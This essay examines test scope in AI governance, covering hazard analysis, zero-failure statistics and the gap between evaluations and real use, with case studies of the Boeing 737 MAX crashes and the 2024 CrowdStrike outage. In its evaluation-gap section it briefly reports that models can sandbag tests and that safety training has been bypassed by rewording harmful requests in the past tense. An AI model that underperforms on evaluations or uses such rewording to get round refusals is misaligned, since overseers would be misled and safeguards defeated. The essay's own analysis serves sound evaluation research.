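# Test scope in AI governance: whether a system was tested against the failures that matter

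## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Test scope is the set of failure modes, inputs, users and conditions that a set of tests covers. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, described with its cause and effect, such as "the chatbot mistakes a child's weight in pounds for kilograms and so recommends more than double the right dose." A description like "the chatbot is unsafe" is too vague to count, because a tester who reads it wouldn't know what to try or what to look for.

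Scope matters in AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules under which organisations build and release AI systems) because many decisions there rest on tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence. Yet a developer can truthfully say "we tested it" when no test covered the failure that later causes harm. Boeing, for example, simulated a fault in its 737 MAX airliner without simulating the fault's cause.

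### From hazards to a public claim

Engineers in older branches of the field decide what to test by first doing a separate hazard analysis, in which they list a system's failure modes and judge how likely and how harmful each one is. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, sets out the usual order. A programme lists the hazards, rates each one, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and then verifies, by testing or some other check, that the measures work. An official with the authority to do so must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it.

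The rating depends on severity and probability. Severity is how much harm a failure mode does when it occurs. The Department of Defense puts any death, or a loss of $10 million or more, in its top category, and injuries that cause no lost workdays in its lowest. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two and rates a catastrophic but improbable mishap Medium, the same as a negligible but frequent one. Rarity alone does not take a hazard off the list. A programme may mark a hazard "eliminated" only when the hazard is no longer there, regardless of any training or warnings.

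Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot to answer questions about doses. Its safety team lists the hazards, with invented drugs and wrong adult doses at the top, but nobody thinks of mix-ups between pounds and kilograms. The team tests the chatbot on 300 questions written from the list, all about adults, and the company announces that it tested the chatbot's dosing advice on 300 questions without an error. The team made its list in good faith, the test ran correctly and the announcement is accurate. But a parent who gives a child's weight in pounds can still get a dangerous answer on the first day, and the test results don't show whether that will happen.

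An AI failure mode can be excluded before anyone writes a test, sometimes by the definition of a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), notes that some definitions leave out harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them, in order to concentrate on other hazards. A search for malfunctions will also miss harm from a system that does exactly what its designers specified. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, treats this kind of harm as a separate category.

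*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies for managing severe risks, describes one company that decides which categories of risk to track before it develops its threat models, or accounts of how harm would come about. The company does require a plausible route to severe harm before it tracks a category. But a danger outside the chosen categories never gets the detailed analysis that might have shown that it should be tracked.

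Tests can leave out operating conditions as easily as failure modes. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that developers and auditors need a stated operating envelope, meaning the uses, users and circumstances for which a system is meant to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. General-purpose AI models usually have no such envelope, and Khlaaf thinks this makes judging their overall safety intractable. Khlaaf proposes assessing each application separately, much as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general.

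Coverage is the share of the relevant failure modes or conditions that at least one test could reveal. It depends on which failure modes and conditions are counted as relevant, so the pharmacy's team could honestly report 100% coverage of its own list. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) proposes a more demanding figure, which weights each requirement by the potential consequence of failing it and counts only requirements with a recorded outcome. This score applies only inside the operating envelope that the evaluator has declared, so a developer could raise its score by declaring a narrower one. Two scores are comparable only if they share an envelope.

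### The arithmetic of a clean result

Even within the conditions that testers sampled, a clean result only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. A system that fails at rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above 30 or so, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore give a bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about one in 1,000.

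Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use it, because some were claiming no deaths or even no complications in keyhole operations. They computed the bound for published series of gallbladder and appendix operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with rates of these outcomes as high as 4 in 1,000 patients or as high as 12 in 100.

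The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Three hundred clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1% and also with a rate of zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the 95% bound in later decisions out of caution may backfire. They prefer that analysts state candidly what they already know about the risk and combine it with the data.

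The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of AI often are not. Many use a benchmark, a fixed, reusable set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and Kaur points out that benchmark writers tend to generate their prompts from a modest number of templates. A model that handles one prompt will probably handle others from the same template. If each template produces 25 prompts, and the results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, a rough correction shows that 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

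For questions of scope, the more serious assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. The bound holds only for the mix of conditions the testers drew from. Three hundred questions about adults, or even three million, put no upper limit on the error rate for questions about children. Kaur gives the general result that a test with no failures on one population of inputs doesn't limit the failure rate in another, unless an added assumption links the two.

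Kaur also tested that assumption by comparing two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what a determined attacker would type.

A failure can also occur during a test without anyone noticing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. AI developers' reports do not always include enough information to answer these questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published results of zero or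 near zero and concluded that a reader cannot assess a 0% without knowing the number of tests behind it. The reader also needs to know how the developer chose the tests and what behaviour it was looking for.

### Rare failures that do most of the harm

Suppose a system has two failure modes. Failure A occurs once in 100 uses and causes 1 unit of harm. Failure B occurs once in 100,000 uses and causes 10,000 units.

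| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in a million uses | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harm in a million uses | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Share of expected harm | about 9% | about 91% |
| Chance of meeting it at least once in 3,000 tests sampled from ordinary use | almost certain | about 3% |

The 3% is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰. A team that tests this way will see A about thirty times and fix it, which removes 9% of the expected harm. When it runs the 3,000 tests again, it will in all likelihood find no failures. By the rule of three, it can then claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. That claim will very probably be true, but the bound is a hundred times B's rate, so it gives no information about B.

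Running more tests of the same kind reduces the chance of missing a rare failure very slowly. Kaur calculates that 5,000 tests would still miss a failure as rare as B 95.1% of the time, and that cutting the chance of a miss to 5% would take 299,572 tests. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. For a failure as common as A, 299 independent tests are enough to cut the chance of a miss to 5%, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large.

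A regulator needs still more clean tests when a mistake would be more serious. For example, a regulator might start from even odds, judge releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and want to distinguish a dangerous failure rate from one half as high. By Kaur's formula, that regulator needs 915 clean tests if the dangerous rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

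Failures too rare to appear in a test can still happen often in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen 10,000 times daily.

Their remedy is to get more information from each test query. They estimate the probability that a query produces a bad answer, even when it usually produces a safe one, and extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it helps with rare failures but not with conditions that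 nobody sampled.

Testers can find B with far fewer tests if they know its cause. Suppose an unusual condition occurs once in 50,000 uses, and B follows half the time. Testers who know about the condition can create it on purpose, and five such tests will reveal B with a probability of about 97%. Those five tests are more likely to reveal B than 300,000 tests drawn from ordinary use.

Testers need a reason to look for the condition, though, and a team that ranks failure modes by frequency will put B last. Testers therefore have to set scope by consequence as well as by frequency. *R-BED* makes this a formal step called materiality. Before any test, evaluators judge a system's purpose, its exposure and the harm it could do, then use that judgement to decide which claims to evaluate and how deeply. With AI, there is an extra reason to rely on severity, because the other half of the rating,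 the probability of failure, is so uncertain. Khlaaf calls this probability an open problem for AI systems, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest assessment of how well current AI tests predict real use. More than 100 experts helped to produce this review of the evidence, some of them nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It attributes this gap to three limits of current methods.

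Many benchmarks do not accurately measure what they claim to measure. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Models can also perform worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. Some dangerous abilities are awkward to test because the tester would have to prompt the model to do dangerous work. These measurement problems can spoil a test even when it targets the right failure mode.

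Even a sound benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer relying on those scores would have seen no reason to delay the release. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of measures for responsible AI, suggests why this happens. Most of the measures it examined apply to one component, usually the model or its outputs, but harm often arises from how components interact and affects people at some distance from the point of measurement.

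Testing before deployment also "cannot anticipate all future failure modes", because general-purpose AI has too many possible uses. Researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, a method that is obvious only in hindsight. Bengio and colleagues add that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which people act as attackers, does not show that the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

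### Omissions that a developer could have avoided

The best defence for a developer whose product has done harm is that no suite of tests can anticipate every failure. A rule that condemned every omission would therefore condemn careful testers along with careless ones. The engineers whose methods AI developers are borrowing do not claim to anticipate every failure either. The Department of Defense expects accident reports and user feedback to reveal new hazards after equipment enters service, and provides for officials to review the risk when they do.

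Tests also take time and money, so regulators cannot simply demand more of them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which reports on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, found no clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

This defence is sound for a failure mode that nobody knew about and that a reasonable search would have missed. It does not apply if the developer knew about the failure mode or could reasonably have found it, and the omission is a failure of governance only in those cases. The standard has to include what the developer could have found, because if only actual knowledge counted, developers would have an incentive not to look.

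People will disagree about what a reasonable search involves, but the Department of Defense's rules offer a starting point. The Department requires a programme to examine the points where people interact with the system and the setting in which they will use it. It also tells programmes to consider accident data, users' knowledge and abilities, and lessons from similar systems. A pharmacist reviewing the chatbot's hazard list would very likely have brought up pounds and kilograms, and consulting one costs little. It would be much harder to blame the company for a failure that needed two unrelated software updates to arrive in the same hour.

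After an accident, almost any cause looks like something someone should have thought of, and a developer with no written hazard list has little evidence to counter that impression. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer searched and missed the failure or never searched. The Department addresses this with a tracking system that the government can access. The contractor uses it to record every hazard it has identified, along with the risk assessments, the measures chosen and the decisions to accept the remaining risk.

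## Boeing 737 MAX: simulating a fault without its cause

Boeing's written hazard list for its 737 MAX airliner included the malfunction behind two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers had rated the malfunction's severity, and pilots had dealt with it in a simulator. But the simulation left out the false sensor reading that caused the malfunction, so it also left out the cockpit alarms that the same reading set off.

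### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

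The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. The aircraft had left and right angle-of-attack sensors, and a high enough reading from either one made MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

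A broken sensor can keep giving a high reading for a whole flight, so this could happen over and over. To end it, the crew had to use a pair of cutout switches, which cut off all electrical commands to the stabilizer, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

### Three flights with a false reading

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's instruments showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's, and the first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm the altitude and later the speed.

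When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

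On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They also had the stick shaker and conflicting readings, but they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down after it had done so several times. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight, and after landing the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts.

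Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, issued an emergency directive. The directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle-of-attack sensor soon read 74.5°, about 59° more than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly countered that movement and fully countered the next one, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then apparently set the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS, but they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which suggests that the switches were no longer set to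 cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

The NTSB (2019) examined the safety assessment that Boeing had carried out years earlier. It noted that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

### How a severity class fixes the evidence

Airliner manufacturers analyze hazards one function at a time in a functional hazard assessment, which also covers functions that act when they should not. They put each resulting condition in a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur and how much evidence they need to show that it will not occur more often. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes.

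| Class | Typical effect | Target probability per flight hour | Evidence the FAA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | Hazard assessment and a design review |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | Hazard assessment and a design review, no calculation |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ or less | Often the service record of similar systems, or an analysis without numbers |
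| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths among others on board | About 10⁻⁷ or less | Usually a detailed analysis, partly numerical |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | Usually a detailed analysis, partly numerical |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all such failures combined. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for each.

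No test programme could demonstrate such a rate directly. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, and even the target for "major" conditions would take 300,000. Engineers instead calculate the rate by estimating how often each component fails, working out which combinations of failures would cause the condition, and multiplying the probabilities of independent failures.

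This arithmetic does not cover crew error. The FAA says that quantifying it is not feasible, both in its current guidance and in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition in force when Boeing designed the 737 MAX. The 1988 edition instead lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly if they have time and the response does not require exceptional skill or strength. The analysis then in effect treats the crew as a component that never fails, so its result depends on whether the manufacturer was right to expect that response.

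### What Boeing simulated

Boeing's assessment listed "uncommanded MCAS" as a hazard, including the case in which MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. To judge the severity, Boeing had pilots face it in an engineering flight simulator. The engineers made the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have. The pilots experienced a turning trim wheel, heavier forces on the control column and a falling nose.

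Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. On all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in Boeing's simulator faced none of these warnings, and the safety report on stabilizer trim that the NTSB reviewed did not mention them.

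When Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator. Boeing concluded that the severity class should stay the same.

### From assumptions to "major" and from "major" to less evidence

Boeing classified the hazard as "major" and told the NTSB that it had done so because of how it expected pilots to respond. It expected them to readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column growing heavier, and to be able to return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes setting the cutout switches.

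The last of these expectations concerned "continuous" movement, but in the accidents the movement stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and resumed five seconds later. The pilots were also dealing with a stall warning and disagreeing instruments. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on each of the three flights, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not go straight to the runaway stabilizer procedure.

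Once Boeing had classified the hazard as "major", it had to show the FAA only that each system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, a manufacturer could often do this with engineering judgement, a design review and the service record of similar systems. A catastrophic hazard called for "a very thorough safety assessment", and its maximum allowed probability was 10,000 times lower.

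The hazard class also mattered for the decision to let one sensor trigger MCAS. Under the 1988 guidance, catastrophic hazards must be extremely improbable, and a manufacturer generally cannot claim that for a condition that a single failure could cause. If Boeing had classed uncommanded MCAS activation as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor at a time would have been very hard to justify. This is an inference, because the NTSB does not state which class would have been correct. Still, the reasoning was close to circular, because Boeing chose the class based on a simulation that left out the sensor's failure, and the class then set the standard that the sensor had to meet.

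Under the guidance, a manufacturer that assumes a failure would be catastrophic does not have to test whether it would be. Severity tests are therefore useful mainly for justifying a milder classification, and a gap in such a test will tend to make the hazard look less serious than it is.

### Why following the process did not expose the gap

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the 737 MAX, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. In its guide to flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve abnormal control forces. The FAA then approved the assessment.

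Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, manufacturers can assume that pilots will respond correctly on the condition that the design minimises the potential for hazardous crew errors. They should also weigh "all relevant factors", including the nature of the failure, when they choose a severity class. A separate regulation requires that pilots be able to understand alerts even when several occur together. The NTSB faulted the guidance for not clearly directing manufacturers to consider multiple alerts when they predicted a pilot's response, although an engineer who read these provisions together might well have asked how pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer while a stall warning was active.

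An FAA reviewer reading the paperwork would have had trouble spotting the omission, because the report on stabilizer trim described the hazard, the simulation and the resulting hazard classification, and all three were consistent. To find the omission, the reviewer would have had to ask what could make MCAS act wrongly and then what else the same fault would do, which meant looking beyond the system under review.

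The problem of competing alerts was already well known. The NTSB cites 1996 FAA research that found the variety of secondary warnings in some aircraft could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry described the existing ways of assessing human error as not "very satisfactory" and called for better ones. French investigators reached a similar conclusion about an Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Blocked airspeed probes had produced a series of messages, and the crew could not work out from them what was wrong.

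A reasonable search would have prevented this omission. A false sensor reading was an obvious way for MCAS to go wrong, because MCAS activated based on that reading. The alerts were part of Boeing's own aircraft, so its engineers could have traced which ones a false reading would trigger. The FAA shares the responsibility because it had evidence of the problem for two decades and did not change its guidance on this point.

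### When simulating the effect alone is enough

There is a reasonable argument for simulating the stabilizer's movement without its cause, as Boeing did. Many different faults can move a stabilizer, and simulating each one takes time and money. Testing the movement itself seems to cover them all, including faults nobody has thought of. The FAA recommends something similar for the first stage of a safety assessment, in which engineers list failures of the whole aircraft's functions without considering how the underlying systems are built.

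Simulating a fault without its cause is sound if pilots are equally likely to respond correctly whatever the cause, or if the simulated version is the hardest to handle. For example, a stuck electrical contact might move the stabilizer and do nothing else, and Boeing's simulation would have represented that fault well. Testing only the effect would also be reasonable if the response were automatic and used none of the equipment that had failed.

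A false angle-of-attack reading meets neither condition, because it changes what the pilots see, hear and feel while they are trying to work out what is happening. The simulated version was also easier for them to handle. Boeing's test therefore covered the stabilizer's movement but gave no assurance about how pilots would respond to it, and the "major" classification depended on that response.

Engineers can test for plausible faults without simulating every one. They can trace each cause forward, list everything it would set off in the cockpit, and group the causes that would look the same to a pilot. They then need only one simulation per group. For MCAS, one more scenario, with a false high angle-of-attack reading, would have covered the fault in both accidents.

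Simulating that scenario might not have changed Boeing's mind. One of the three crews controlled the aircraft, so a single successful session would have proved little. If one crew in three failed, a test with eight independent crews would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. The crews would also need to resemble the pilots who later fly the aircraft. After the accidents, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the human side of certification. GAMA (2023) lists "representative pilots" among its twelve topics, along with assumptions about crews and pilot response time.

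### What the NTSB recommended and what has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider the 737 MAX assessments that assumed an immediate, correct response from pilots, taking account of every alert that could accompany the failure, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other US-certified airliners and large transport aircraft.
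3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to act on it.
4. Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Make those methods part of certification, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first.
7. Require aircraft to have such systems.

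Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash repeated all seven NTSB recommendations and added 25 of its own, according to NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As the U.S. Code records, the act ordered the FAA to carry out the second and third recommendations within a year. It also ordered the agency to write rules requiring manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner to assess failures using "realistic pilot response times" and to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. The FAA's guidance must ensure appropriate review of any change whose hazard is classed as "major" or above, so a change in the class Boeing gave MCAS would no longer avoid that review.

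Another provision applies regardless of severity class. Manufacturers must now disclose to the FAA the failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and must submit a safety assessment of that system. A manufacturer that knowingly fails to comply faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The FAA (2021) said it would implement all the 737 MAX recommendations together with the Act. Its main revision of the safety assessment rules, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024 but deals largely with a different problem, failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs. The FAA names four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of which is among the seven from 2019.

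The guidance the FAA issued alongside the rule comes closer to the MCAS case. When a safety case depends on the crew, a manufacturer should now verify that the pilots will get the necessary indications and recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and human-performance specialists, and consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The guidance also lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible source of simultaneous failures, an example missing from the 1988 list.

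These improvements still leave room for the old mistake. The guidance is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. Under it, specialists' conclusions "may need" confirmation in a simulator or in flight when a situation is complex. A manufacturer may still assume that pilots will respond correctly if it judges that they can recognise the problem and that the workload is not excessive.

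Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the section that follows it, Congress has also barred the FAA since December 2022 from certifying a new type of airliner unless its alerting system helps the crew decide what to deal with first. Designs are exempt if their makers applied for certification before the Act passed. The 737 MAX family has a separate timetable, which starts when the FAA certifies the 737-10, its longest version. Newly built MAX aircraft will need FAA-approved safety enhancements starting one year after that certification, and every MAX in operation will need them starting three years after it.

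The provision that most closely addresses Boeing's error would bar the FAA from certifying an airliner unless the manufacturer had based its assumptions about pilot response times on tests, analysis or other technical validation. Under the U.S. Code as of April 2026, this bar takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review of such assumptions. The Act lets the FAA decide which of the experts' recommendations require regulations.

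## CrowdStrike 2024: test data that could not trigger the fault

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The underlying fault had been in CrowdStrike's software since February, and the software had passed every test. Unlike Boeing, which had simulated the effect of a fault without its cause, CrowdStrike did run the feature that contained the fault, but only with test data that could not trigger it.

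### What the sensor and its updates do

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor watches what other programs do, such as starting processes or writing files, and compares this with patterns typical of attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security products run there so that they can see the whole system, start early enough to catch malware that loads first, and be hard to disable. But kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary application, so a fault there can crash the whole computer.

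CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first, new versions of the sensor, contains program code. CrowdStrike tests these versions, installs them on its own machines and gives them to early adopters before offering them to everyone. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. The second, Rapid Response Content, is data that specifies which patterns the existing code should look for. In July 2024 it had no such stages, because its purpose was to respond quickly to new attacks.

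The sensor's code includes templates, which work like blank forms with numbered fields. CrowdStrike's engineers describe an attack by filling in a form, and the sensor compares the form with what is happening on the computer. Each field can contain a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined this template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

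The mismatch did no harm while field 21 contained a wildcard, because a wildcard accepts any value and the sensor did not need to read one. When field 21 contained a specific pattern, the sensor had to look up the 21st item in a list of 20. It treated whatever was next in memory as the address of some text and tried to read from that address. The code checked that the address was not zero, a common sign of a missing value, but not that the list had a 21st item. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. Microsoft confirmed the error, known as an out-of-bounds read, from its own crash reports.

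### Why every check passed

| Check | What it involved | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests during development and release | 12 fixed test cases on all supported Windows versions | The test data, chosen by hand, always had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test on 5 March | One completed form on a variety of operating systems and workloads | The form matched any possible value |
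| Content Validator, a program that checks completed forms before release | A comparison with the file that defined the template | The file listed 21 inputs, so a form that used all 21 looked correct |
| Four live releases, one on 5 March and three in April | Completed forms running on customers' computers | All four had a wildcard in field 21 |

Of these checks, only the validator's examination of the July update involved a specific pattern in field 21. The validator passed the update because it compared one description with another and did not compare either with the code that supplied the values.

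Microsoft had also certified the sensor's kernel driver, but SecurityWeek points out that the crash came from content passed to the driver from outside. Certification tests use the content files current at the time, so tests of a sensor released in February could not have included a file written in July.

Several checks catch more faults than one only if they can miss different faults. If three independent checks each miss a fault one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in 1,000. But the automated tests, the stress test and the live releases all used a wildcard in field 21, so once one of them had missed the fault, the others were certain to miss it too.

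### Filling in a field without testing it

A small invented suite shows how test data can include every field and still leave one untested.

| | Fields 1–7 | Fields 8–14 | Fields 15–20 | Field 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | specific | wildcard | wildcard | wildcard |
| Test B | wildcard | specific | wildcard | wildcard |
| Test C | wildcard | wildcard | specific | wildcard |
| Does any test fill in the field? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
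| Does any test make the sensor read its value? | yes | yes | yes | no |

This suite covers 21 of 21 fields if every field with an entry counts, but 20 of 21 if only fields whose values the sensor has to read count.

CrowdStrike's choice of data was not obviously careless, because the tests resembled actual use at the time. CrowdStrike had picked the 12 cases to be "representative of broader operational expectations", and its first four live releases did use a wildcard in field 21. But its engineers could change that use whenever they liked. The tool they used to complete forms was based on the same file that listed 21 fields. To cover what the engineers might do, the tests had to be based on what the form allowed, including entries that nobody had yet made.

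### 19 July 2024

At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more completed forms, one with a specific pattern in field 21. When Windows next notified a sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the missing value and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had not yet received it.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut off access to healthcare and banking. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

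CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the forms: the stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier releases. None of them involved running the new forms on a test machine. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, is suing CrowdStrike, and KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a Georgia judge has allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence. Delta alleges that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's own technical account supports this allegation, because the crash did not require unusual hardware or a rare sequence of events.

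CrowdStrike stresses that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code. Like Boeing's "major" classification, that distinction determined how much testing the update received. But the new data made the sensor carry out an instruction it had never carried out with this template, so the update could be as dangerous as new code.

A reasonable search would have found this failure mode. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a ranking that lists out-of-bounds reads as the sixth most common software weakness in 2024, and CrowdStrike's own form included field 21. One more test case, with a specific pattern in field 21, would have exposed the fault.

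### "We test more than anyone else"

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued. One of the statements they called misleading was chief executive George Kurtz's 2022 remark to investors that "We test more than anyone else". In *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas concluded from the context that Kurtz was talking about testing whether Falcon stops security breaches, and that no reasonable investor would have thought he meant tests for bugs and crashes. A security product can fail by missing an attack or by crashing the computer it protects, and on the court's reading, Kurtz's claim was only about missed attacks.

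The court also found it more plausible that investors understood that Rapid Response Content did not go through normal testing and rollout. It dismissed the case but left the shareholders free to file again, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026). The court thought two of the statements at issue could plausibly have been misleading, but that the shareholders had not made an adequate case that the company intended to deceive.

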